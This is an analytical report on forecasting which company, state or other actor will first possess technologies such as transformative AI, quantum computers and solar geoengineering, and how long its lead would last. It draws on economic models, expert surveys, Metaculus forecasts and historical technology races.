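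The percentages in the table are estimates of the chance that progress would keep getting faster, assuming that AI has already taken over all the relevant work and that regulation or war doesn't get in the way. They are therefore not the overall chances that each explosion will happen. Since each explosion includes the loops in the row above, a forecaster can subtract each row from the one below it. Under the same assumptions, there is a 50% chance that software is enough, 25% that progress accelerates only with better chips as well, 15% that it also needs automated factories, and 10% that it doesn't accelerate at all. These four figures are a rough version of the pathway term in the formula for first possession, P(k | t), and they leave about even odds that chip makers and other industries have little influence.

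#### Can software run ahead of computing power?

The 50% for software depends mostly on how hard new ideas are to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the AI labour available for the next round, so each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, the added labour doesn't make up for new ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows.

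Davidson and colleagues report an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. To see how much that range matters, suppose that the stock of chips is fixed and that AI research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What follows |
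|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | The third doubling takes two years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | The tenth doubling takes about a month |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | The tenth doubling takes about a day |

The bottom row is unrealistic as long as a new model takes three months to train, although developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster. The same published range still includes both a software explosion that ends almost immediately and one that puts a developer well ahead of every rival.

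A sceptic can argue that r is probably at the low end because researchers need chips to test their ideas by training models. AI researchers also need chips to run on, and a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than before. Past progress doesn't settle the matter because the stock of chips was never fixed. In the figures that Davidson and colleagues use, computing power for training grew about 4.2-fold each year while algorithms became about three times as efficient. Some of the improvement in algorithms may have come from having more chips to test them on.

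Davidson and colleagues partly account for this. They cite limits on computing power as one reason a leap to superintelligence within days is very unlikely, and they estimate r for cognitive work alone. But if experiments are the scarce input, the owners of existing chips and algorithms will not extend their lead without help, and companies further up the supply chain will keep their influence.

The evidence from 2026 favours a faster software loop but doesn't resolve the objection. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which shows that AI labour can already make a large difference. Davidson and colleagues expect such a jump whenever AI first takes over a kind of work, even if the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating afterwards. To distinguish a temporary jump from sustained acceleration, forecasters would need to see whether the speed-up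 keeps growing without a matching increase in chips.

Power could also concentrate and then spread again. In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, a software explosion stalls after about a thousandfold improvement, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. The leading company would have much better AI than anyone else but would depend on suppliers to improve it further. The suppliers' bargaining power would depend on what the company could do with the AI it already had.

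The countries in the table are based on who owned chips and factories in early 2025. If the explosion comes in the late 2030s, China may have a chip industry that matches the West's, as in one of Ord's scenarios. A software explosion would then be less likely to happen in the United States.

#### What AI changes first

AI may alter who has power well before any intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that forecasters should ask which large change will come first, because it will affect how the later ones go. The essay sketches three paths:

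- AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an explosion, so today's institutions have to deal with it.
- AI agents first transform the economy. There are more billionaires and many more people out of work, and quite different groups may be in power when AGI arrives.
- AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Governments and companies may then understand their situation better than anyone can today, or their AI assistants may mislead them.

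A list of candidates drawn from today's companies and governments is most reliable on the first path. Forethought doubts that this path deserves the attention it gets, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and today's AI already seems close to what the other changes would need. The main counterargument is that AGI might arrive before anything else has had time to spread.

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which strengthens the argument from speed because it would leave little time for new elites to form or for a different government to take office. But governments are unlikely to be completely surprised, since AI was already important enough in June 2026 for the US government to use export controls against its own leading developer. Forethought adds that investors and governments can push some uses of AI ahead of others, and may do so because of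 who would benefit.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer uses quantum effects to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. Its basic units, qubits, are fragile, so builders have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. A large enough machine could break much of the encryption that protects data today.

The Global Risk Institute surveys experts each year on when someone will build a machine able to factor a 2048-bit number within 24 hours, which would break a widely used form of encryption. In the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts gave an average probability of 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts chose from ranges of probability, and the two figures in each pair come from the bottom and top of those ranges. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* gave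 ten-year figures of 19–34%.

Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows which hardware future quantum computers will use. For the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), experts rated the main types on their potential to produce a computer with about 100 logical qubits within ten years. Superconducting circuits ranked first, closely followed by cold atoms (also called neutral atoms), which had overtaken trapped ions. Some experts expected the winning machine to combine several types.

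Respondents to the latest survey described progress with neutral-atom machines as "truly spectacular", according to Ivezic (2026), a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Each type of quantum computer still has its own engineering problem: neutral-atom machines are slow, superconducting ones need better connections between their parts, and machines that compute with light lose photons.

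Who will have quantum computers depends partly on which type of hardware succeeds, because the candidates have bet on different types. Large technology companies have long favoured superconducting circuits, which have absorbed at least €3 billion in research and development, according to ie.foundation (2025). Neutral-atom systems became contenders more recently. The foundation considers the lack of agreement on the best route good news for Europe, since the United States and China have spent vast sums without either gaining a decisive lead. The spending on superconducting circuits will have bought a head start if they succeed, but much of it may be worth little if neutral atoms win, and smaller companies will then have a better chance.

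DARPA, a research agency of the US military, is supporting several routes to a quantum computer at once, much as the Manhattan Project supported several routes to the bomb. In October 2026 it moved Atom Computing (neutral atoms), IBM (superconducting circuits), IonQ (trapped ions) and Diraq (electron spins in silicon) into the final stage of a programme to test whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. Atom Computing says the stage brings up to $300 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). DARPA's bet on the United States therefore depends much less on which hardware works than any one company's bet on itself does.

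Even superconducting qubits, the best-funded route, are far from the scale needed to break encryption. Google estimates that 500,000 of them could break another common form of encryption in 18 minutes, but its current chip has 105, according to Physics World. Google's researchers warn against expecting gradual progress, because advances come from overcoming particular barriers to scaling.

Ivezic notes that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2048-bit encryption has also fallen, from 20 million in 2019 to under one million in May 2025. A later paper puts it below 100,000 on aggressive assumptions. Anyone can read these papers, so they help every builder whose hardware can use the new methods. They could also put the task within reach of companies that could never have built a machine with 20 million qubits.

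The experts see North America in the lead, by a margin that has grown over the past two surveys. They consider China the most likely challenger within five years. They rank Europe level with China today but doubt it will stay level. Daniel Gottesman, one of the respondents, says Europe has neither the corporate investment of North America nor the government commitment of China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025) similarly finds that the United States leads most quantum research while China relies on industrial-scale funding and central coordination.

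The survey is weakest on China. None of the 26 respondents works there, and 21 work in North America or Europe. Most of those who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. A forecaster can see a listed company's spending and qubit count but may not see a state laboratory at all, so step 3 is unreliable for China, the challenger the experts take most seriously. "North America" also contains several rival companies and a government, so a forecaster can't tell from its lead who would possess the first machine.

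### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back into space. In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release a substance such as sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would form tiny reflective particles. The technique seems to work best at about 20 km, and most existing aircraft can't safely fly that high. Researchers therefore assumed that a large programme would need a fleet of specially designed planes, according to Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds*.

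Some experts expect at least ten years of engineering between the first large-scale funding and deployment. Duffey writes in *SAI* that some people find this barrier reassuring. It would limit the candidates to actors with a lot of money and patience, and give everyone else time to deliberate or object.

Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*, used a climate model to study an easier route. The stratosphere begins at around 18 km near the equator but below 10 km near the poles. Large jets such as the Boeing 777 can fly at about 13 km, so they can reach the stratosphere at high latitudes. Particles released there fall out within a year, and the planes would have to spray in spring and early summer, when there is sunlight to reflect.

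Low-altitude injection is easier but needs more material for the same cooling. The 2025 study found it about a third as effective as high-altitude injection, according to SciTechDaily. A follow-up by Duffey, Lee and colleagues, *The global climate response to High-Latitude Low-Altitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (HiLLA-SAI)*, used three climate models and found a higher figure, which Duffey puts at close to a half.

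| Route | Aircraft | Global cooling per tonne | Sulphur dioxide for the same cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 km, subtropics | New design | 100% | 1 |
| 15 km, high latitudes | Existing jets, modified if that proves possible | About 65% | About 1.5 times |
| 13 km, high latitudes | Existing jets | About 50% | About 2 times |

Doubling the sulphur dioxide would increase side effects, including acid deposition and possibly damage to the ozone layer. But large jets carry much heavier loads than planes designed to fly at 20 km, so they would need fewer flights per tonne. According to the 2025 study, the easier route could let more actors deploy the technology, allow an earlier start and perhaps raise the risk that somebody acts alone.

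The study does not name the new candidates, but step 3 gives some idea of them. Airlines, freight companies and air forces in many countries already operate large jets, so candidates would not need to be able to design an aircraft. They would still need money, airfields from which planes can reach high latitudes, and the ability to repeat the flights every year. A medium-sized country might manage that, but a rich individual would also need a government willing to let the planes take off.

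The route also affects who would want to use it. High-latitude injection at 15 km cools the Arctic about as well per tonne as high-altitude injection does, but in the tropics high-latitude injection is only about a third to a half as effective. A northern country worried about melting ice therefore has a stronger reason to choose it than a tropical country worried about heat. An actor in a hurry may also choose it, even though Duffey argues that its effects on tropical rain are still poorly understood. Duffey argues that the choice of method should instead depend on its effects on the climate, particularly for the most vulnerable people.

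This route also brings the arrival date forward. If a government no longer has to spend ten years developing aircraft, one now in office could be the first to have the technology. A forecast that updated the list of actors but kept the old date would miss this possibility.

### Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation

For some technologies, step 2 is mostly guesswork. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by positioning molecules precisely. Nobody has built such a system, and nobody knows whether the first would require a national programme or a small laboratory with a good idea.

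Later systems might be much cheaper than the first. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, warned that a small factory able to copy itself could multiply very quickly. If so, the second owner would need a copy of the factory, its designs and some raw materials. The cost of the first factory would then be an even worse guide to who could get the next one than the cost of the Oak Ridge plant was.

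Brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain in software closely enough for the copy to think as the original does. It needs a way to scan the brain in enough detail, a good model of how its cells work, and enough computing power to run the result. Whichever of these is developed last helps determine who builds the first emulation. If it is scanning, the candidates are the groups with the best microscopes.

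Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) examines how who can build human-level AI depends on whether computing power or software is the last input to arrive. If computing power comes last, the first system will probably need one of the world's largest computers, likely owned by a government or a very large company. Rivals can watch the hardware improve and prepare. If software comes last, powerful computers will already be plentiful, so a small group could make the final discovery and, if it could rent enough machines, run a great many copies of the system within days.

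## Which type of possessor comes first: company, state, coalition or individual

Even if the pathway to a technology is cheap, several kinds of actor could take it first. A forecaster can sort the candidates into six types. Predicting the winner's type is often easier than predicting which candidate will win, because several companies may be close together while no government has a serious programme.

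| Type | What favours it | Main weakness | Past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | Customers who will pay, ideally for early versions too | Little reason to build what it can't sell | Today's leading AI models |
| State programme | Military value, a need for secrecy, or costs too large and uncertain for investors | Slow budgets and trouble hiring specialists | The atomic bomb |
| Non-profit or university | Cheap research that depends on new ideas | Little money for large facilities | CRISPR gene editing |
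| International coalition | Costs that members want to share, or a wish to stop any one of them acting alone | Slow agreement and leaky secrets | The Human Genome Project |
| Open community | Work that volunteers can divide up and do on ordinary computers | No secrecy and no expensive equipment | The Linux operating system |
| Individual | One good idea and cheap equipment | Can't do anything that takes an organisation | Bitcoin, if its unknown inventor was one person |

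When a technology has both great military value and great commercial value, the table favours both companies and states. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by the think tank IAPS, sorts 35 American innovations by whether the federal government led the project, but the answer still depends heavily on which past technologies a forecaster compares with AI.

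| Comparison class | Projects led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% |

Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes. If the classes count equally, the report's statistical tool gives a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The interval is wide partly because 35 cases are very little data for five classes. The list of cases also leaves out technologies that several countries developed, such as electricity and the railway, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a coalition is to come first.

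### Money and organisation

Cost and organisational skill are the two main variables in adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory predicts which states will adopt a major military innovation once somebody has shown what it can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. A *Book Review* of Horowitz's work explains the steps:

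1. Estimate how much money the innovation requires. The cost of each unit matters most, and an innovation that also has civilian uses requires less.
2. Estimate how much the armed forces would have to change their doctrine, education and training.
3. Find out how much money and organisational capacity each state has. For organisation, Horowitz looks at how broadly the armed forces define their task, how much they spend on experiments, and how long ago the country changed regime or lost a major war. Older organisations are supposed to be more rigid.
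4. Compare the two. A state that exceeds both requirements can adopt the innovation successfully. One that falls short may try and fail, look for a way to counter the innovation, seek allies or stay neutral.

Horowitz rates aircraft carriers high on both the money and the reorganisation they require, and battleships medium on both. Nuclear weapons need a lot of money but little reorganisation, while suicide terrorism is cheap but hard for many organisations to adopt. Expensive innovations tend to strengthen countries that are already powerful, and cheap ones tend to threaten them.

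The aircraft carrier shows why forecasters should consider organisation as a separate step. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed. A forecaster in 1918 could have correctly named Britain as the first possessor and still been wrong about who would benefit.

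The theory covers what states can do much better than what they want to do, a weakness that Kemp's work on centrifuges also exposed. The *Book Review* points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, and that South Korea dropped its programme once the United States promised protection. Organisational capacity is also hard to measure in advance. Analysts can easily end up inferring it from a state's success, which is no use for forecasting. Even the age measure is doubtful, since an old organisation may have survived because it is good at adapting.

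Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI for narrow tasks such as recognising images. If armed forces can use much the same algorithms as shops and banks, companies will spread the technology around the world. If the best military AI comes out of defence research instead, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest companies and countries, the first adopters will gain more. Frontier AI has turned out to be commercial and extremely expensive, which favours very large companies, the firms they supply, and a few rich states if they decide to compete.

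Companies also have an organisational advantage. A firm founded to build AI hardly has to change to do so, whereas a government would have to recruit people it has never employed in large numbers. Four of the eleven participants in the IAPS workshop thought government laboratories were too far behind in computing power, and especially in talent, to catch up in time.

Armed forces also tend to resist technologies that threaten the status of their senior people. Horowitz contrasts Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage and threatens no prestigious job, with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land itself on a carrier but that the US military declined to fund further. But Horowitz's theory is about adoption after somebody has demonstrated the technology, so a forecaster who uses it to predict the first possessor is assuming that the same two requirements apply to inventors.

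### Incumbents and entrants

Adoption-capacity theory doesn't help much in predicting which company will come first. Economists have two well-known models of a race between an incumbent, which already dominates a market, and an entrant. In a 1982 model by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, the incumbent buys the invention to keep the entrant out. In a 1983 model by Jennifer Reinganum, the entrant is more likely to win.

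Both models start from a firm's incentive to innovate, which *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines as the difference between what the firm can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it didn't. The models give different answers because they assume different things about what happens if the incumbent fails to innovate.

Gilbert and Newbery treat the race as an auction for a patented product. If the incumbent doesn't buy the patent, the entrant certainly will. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale*, set out the comparison. Let M be the incumbent's profit if it buys the patent, I its profit if the entrant buys it, and E the entrant's profit in that case. The incumbent will pay up to M − I and the entrant up to E, so the incumbent wins if

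M > I + E

This usually holds because competition lowers prices, so a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined. The incumbent may even buy the patent and never use it.

Reinganum changes two assumptions. First, the innovation is drastic, meaning the winner can drive its rival out of the market and still charge a monopoly price. Second, success is uncertain, so if the incumbent doesn't succeed this year, probably nobody will, and it keeps its existing profits. Unlike an entrant, an incumbent that succeeds partly replaces its own business.

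Some made-up numbers can show how both assumptions matter. Suppose the incumbent now earns $100 million a year. A modest innovation would raise this to $120 million, but if the entrant got it, the incumbent would earn $40 million and the entrant $50 million. A drastic innovation would give the winner $150 million and the loser nothing. Let q be the chance that the entrant will succeed this year if the incumbent doesn't. The incumbent's gain from success is then

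profit if it wins − (1 − q) × current profit − q × profit if the entrant wins

The entrant earns nothing unless it wins, so its gain is simply its profit from winning.

| Innovation | Entrant certain to succeed otherwise (q = 100%) | Entrant unlikely to succeed otherwise (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Incumbent gains 80, entrant 50 | Incumbent gains 26, entrant 50 |
| Drastic | Incumbent gains 150, entrant 150 | Incumbent gains 60, entrant 150 |

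Gilbert and Newbery's result is in the top left and Reinganum's is in the bottom right. When an innovation is drastic, the incumbent never has more to gain than the entrant, and has much less to gain if it feels safe. Reinganum (1984) concludes in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that the incumbent will invest less than its challenger and win less than half the time. As the threat from the entrant grows, the incumbent has less reason to hold back.

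Delbono and Lambertini argue that uncertainty only partly explains why incumbents lose. Even in an auction with no uncertainty, an incumbent can lose if making two products together costs it more than making them separately. But if production costs rise steeply enough with output, the incumbent wins, because no cost-saving invention is drastic when the firm with the old method always keeps some of the market.

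Salant (1982) makes a different objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If firms can sell patents after the race, an entrant that is better at research will always win, and the two firms can then agree on who uses the invention. The result is always a monopoly, but either firm could end up with it. The first possessor may therefore sell the technology, or itself, to the company it beat.

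### Who holds the inputs for AI

AI developers all need computing power, so its distribution shows roughly which types of actor could build the most capable systems. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by the research group Epoch AI, industry's share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. Epoch AI found that public computing power still grew 1.8-fold each year, but private computing power grew 2.7-fold.

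The United States had about 75% of the total in May 2025 and China 15%. These shares are based on where the machines are, and a company in one country can rent machines in another. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022.

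Private spending on AI also far exceeds state research budgets. The Council on Foreign Relations puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, and federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The ratio of about 33 to 1 exaggerates the gap, because the federal figure excludes defence and the private one includes much more than research. But OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly fifteen times the federal figure.

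These numbers are what governments have chosen to spend, which can be much less than they could afford. The IAPS report notes that a national security shock could lead the US government to outspend industry, and the Pentagon's budget is large enough for a serious attempt. But the government could buy chips faster than it could assemble a research team, and a programme that started late would need both.

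The largest owners of chips are not always the largest developers of frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer was using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
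|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

### Do the models fit AI companies?

Google and Meta were large, profitable companies long before the current AI boom, while OpenAI and Anthropic started with no existing business to protect. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably using slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, although the uncertainty intervals overlap too much to be sure. Anthropic was probably using more than Meta. This suggests that incumbents don't always pre-empt their rivals, even when they have a stock of chips as large as Google's.

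Reinganum's model fits the earlier part of the story fairly well. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google released a comparable product. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so it had some reason not to rush out a product that answers questions directly. Once ChatGPT showed that a rival could succeed, Google had much less reason to wait. This corresponds to moving from the right-hand column of the table to the left, where the two firms have equally strong incentives. Google and OpenAI have since been close in the race.

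The story also fits a simpler explanation, that large organisations are bad at radical change even when they want it. In the photolithography equipment industry, established firms' research on radical innovations was much less productive than entrants'. A forecaster who sees an incumbent fall behind can't easily tell whether it lacked the incentive to change or the ability.

Neither model includes the arrangement that now dominates the industry, in which incumbents rent computing power to the entrants competing with them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's main suppliers include Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Google therefore earns money from Anthropic's success as well as its own. Even if Google has no wish to protect its search business, it may give Google DeepMind less computing power because renting out the rest is profitable.

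The labels "incumbent" and "newcomer" also fit less well now that OpenAI serves around a billion people and has its own business to protect from the next newcomer. And the models can only help to forecast which company will get the technology first, such as OpenAI or Google's parent company, Alphabet. They don't help to forecast whether a company will get it before a state, coalition or individual does.

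### What forecasters expect

The Metaculus crowd also expects a company to be first. The table shows its forecasts from July 2025. The first column comes from a single question with six options, and the second from separate yes-or-no questions about AGI.

| Who builds it first | Transformative AI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | 76% | 90% |
| Government | 15% | 11% |
| Non-profit | 5% | 8% |
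| Open-source community | 5% | – |
| University | 4% | – |
| Other | 1% | – |

The first column adds up to 106% because Metaculus treats the question as a group, with a separate forecast for each of the six options, and these need not sum to 100%. If the options don't overlap, dividing each forecast by 1.06 gives for-profit companies about 72% and governments 14%. If they do overlap, as when a company releases its work as open source, a total above 100% may be correct and the forecaster shouldn't rescale the forecasts.

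The AGI questions are about a different event. AGI could arrive some time before AI becomes transformative, which would give governments longer to take over or start their own projects. The AGI questions also opened in November 2021, two years before the transformative AI question, so the forecasters are probably different. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question about companies may also think less about the alternatives than someone who sees them listed. The forecasts don't show how much each of these factors matters.

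The AGI forecasts have hardly moved. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a for-profit company an 89% chance in October 2024, with 125 forecasters, and 87% in October 2026, with 129. The forecast for a government project went from 10% with 90 forecasters to 11% with 97. Only a few people joined either question in those two years, so the stability may reflect lack of attention as much as settled opinion. The transformative AI question had 104 forecasters in June 2026, according to Metaculus.

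Neither set of options includes an international coalition or an individual. A forecaster who expects several governments to build AGI together would presumably have to choose "government" or "other", so these forecasts can't show how likely people think a coalition is.

The crowd's view of which company will be first has changed more. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened in August 2025, forecasters divide 100% probability among the options.

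| Reading | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reading, 2025 | 61 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |

Anthropic gained almost nine percentage points between November and June, mostly from smaller candidates, and overtook OpenAI. Alphabet is still the favourite, but Anthropic and OpenAI together have 48%, up from 39% in the early reading. Only 98 people had forecast on the question by October 2026, which is few for such an open race.

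Participants in the IAPS workshop gave governments a much better chance. The six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered AI that makes research on better algorithms ten times as fast. Assuming that such AI is first built in the United States, by the end of 2035, they gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build it, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. They reached little agreement in several hours of discussion.

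Metaculus gave a government project 13% at around the same time. Much of the difference may come from what counts as one. The workshop divided its 34% into five forms:

- a consortium of laboratories led by the government (14%);
- a single private contractor (9%);
- a government laboratory (4%);
- a company that the government nationalises during the project (4%);
- a company that the government legally compels to build the system (3%).

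Only the government laboratory and nationalisation would necessarily put the work in a state laboratory, and together they account for 8%. Private companies could do the work in all the cases that make up the other 26 percentage points, and a Metaculus forecaster might well have counted some of those cases as for-profit. The workshop also covered only the United States, and its participants had seen the record of past government projects, which led eight of the eleven to raise their estimates.

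The workshop's 34% chance of a government-led project is an average over all arrival dates up to 2035. Four participants thought AI this capable could arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had set up a project. If Lifland and colleagues are right that very capable AI may well arrive before 2028, the chance should be lower than 34%. The main argument for a higher chance is national security. Several participants thought a Chinese lead would make government action, including compulsion, more likely.

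### Hybrids and how to score them

Many projects belong to more than one type. The US government paid for the atomic bomb and directed the work, but the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford. Most people would call the project a state programme, though someone who classified it by who employed its scientists and engineers might not.

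Current AI projects are at least as mixed. Epoch AI labels both a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a project by the Saudi firm Humain "Public/Private". Nvidia counts about 15% of its 2025 AI sales as "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, but companies seem to own most of these projects. Epoch AI's figures for China cover purchases by companies there and don't measure what the Chinese state owns.

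This becomes a practical problem when somebody has to score a forecast. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a company builds the first AGI under a Pentagon contract, and a forecaster had given for-profit companies an 87% chance of being first. The score is (1 − 0.87)², or about 0.02, if the judge decides that the company did it, but 0.87², or about 0.76, if the judge decides that the government did.

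Metaculus partly avoids this by asking separate questions, which can both resolve as "yes" if a research group is part of both a for-profit corporation and a government project. As a result, subtracting the company forecast from 100% doesn't give the chance of a state project. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave 12% to a separate question about a "nationalized organization", slightly more than they had given a government project two months earlier. Every nationalised AI developer would seem to be a government project, so the forecast for a government project ought to be at least as high as the one for a nationalised organisation.

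The IAPS workshop used a stricter rule, under which a project is government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop development and also acquires a copy of the finished system that it can deploy as it chooses. A president who could halt a company's training run but never received the model would meet only the first condition, and a law requiring companies to hand over copies of certain finished models would meet only the second. Ordinary customers, including military ones, meet neither condition, so the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran didn't make Claude a government project.

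Even this rule leaves some odd cases. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory counts as a government laboratory because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner runs it. A company that signs a contract willingly counts as a contractor even if the government later forces it to put that contract first. And if the government nationalised a company a week after its system crossed the threshold, the question would still resolve as private development, although the state would have the system from then on.

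## How long the first possessor keeps its lead

A forecaster estimating how long a lead will last has to ask how rivals could catch up and whether they could instead hold the leader back.

### How leads end

| How the lead ends | What speeds it up | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Independent work | Proof that the technology works, published research | Scarce materials or chips, rivals that decide not to try |
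| Hiring | A few people who know the whole design | Secrecy within the project, limits on joining a rival |
| Theft | A design that fits on a disk | Good security, skills that nobody has written down |
| Imitation from outputs | A product that anyone can buy or question | Restrictions on customers, hidden workings |
| Sale | A leader that needs money or allies | Export controls |
| Open release | A developer that earns its money elsewhere | Commercial and safety worries |
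| Sabotage | A few large, fragile facilities | Hidden or scattered facilities, fear of retaliation |

Eighteenth-century Britain tried to protect its lead in textiles by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which fought Western aircraft over Korea a few years later.

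Theft is more useful for some technologies than for others. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and find uranium. Someone who steals the parameters of a trained AI model has the finished technology and needs only enough computers to run it.

A developer that openly releases a model's weights loses its lead over everyone at once and can't reverse the release. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some developers release weights because they profit from something else, such as hardware for Nvidia or cloud services for Alibaba.

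Developers seem to be getting more reluctant to publish their models' weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1, and never published those of Behemoth.

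### Leads in past technology races

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the years in which countries acquired six strategically important technologies. The table adds months where the date of the first test or flight is well known.

| Technology | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
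| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About 1 year |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Several of these leads depend on the choice of threshold. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 got only a small part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union didn't test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space didn't orbit the Earth, and no American did until ten months after Yuri Gagarin. The years for intercontinental missiles seem to be when they entered service. Measured by the first successful long-range test, the Soviet Union was ahead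 by more than a year.

These cases are a poor sample of technologies in general, because they all come from a contest in which two very large states were trying hard to match each other. The third country usually took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, seven years after the United States, and China became the third country to launch a person into space in 2003. Bostrom also mentions far longer leads from times when people and ideas travelled slowly, such as China keeping silk production secret for more than two thousand years.

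### The lead in AI

Researchers usually measure leads in AI by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, or American models with Chinese ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The basic method is to score models on a set of tests, take the follower's best model, and find when the leader first had one that did as well.

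On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

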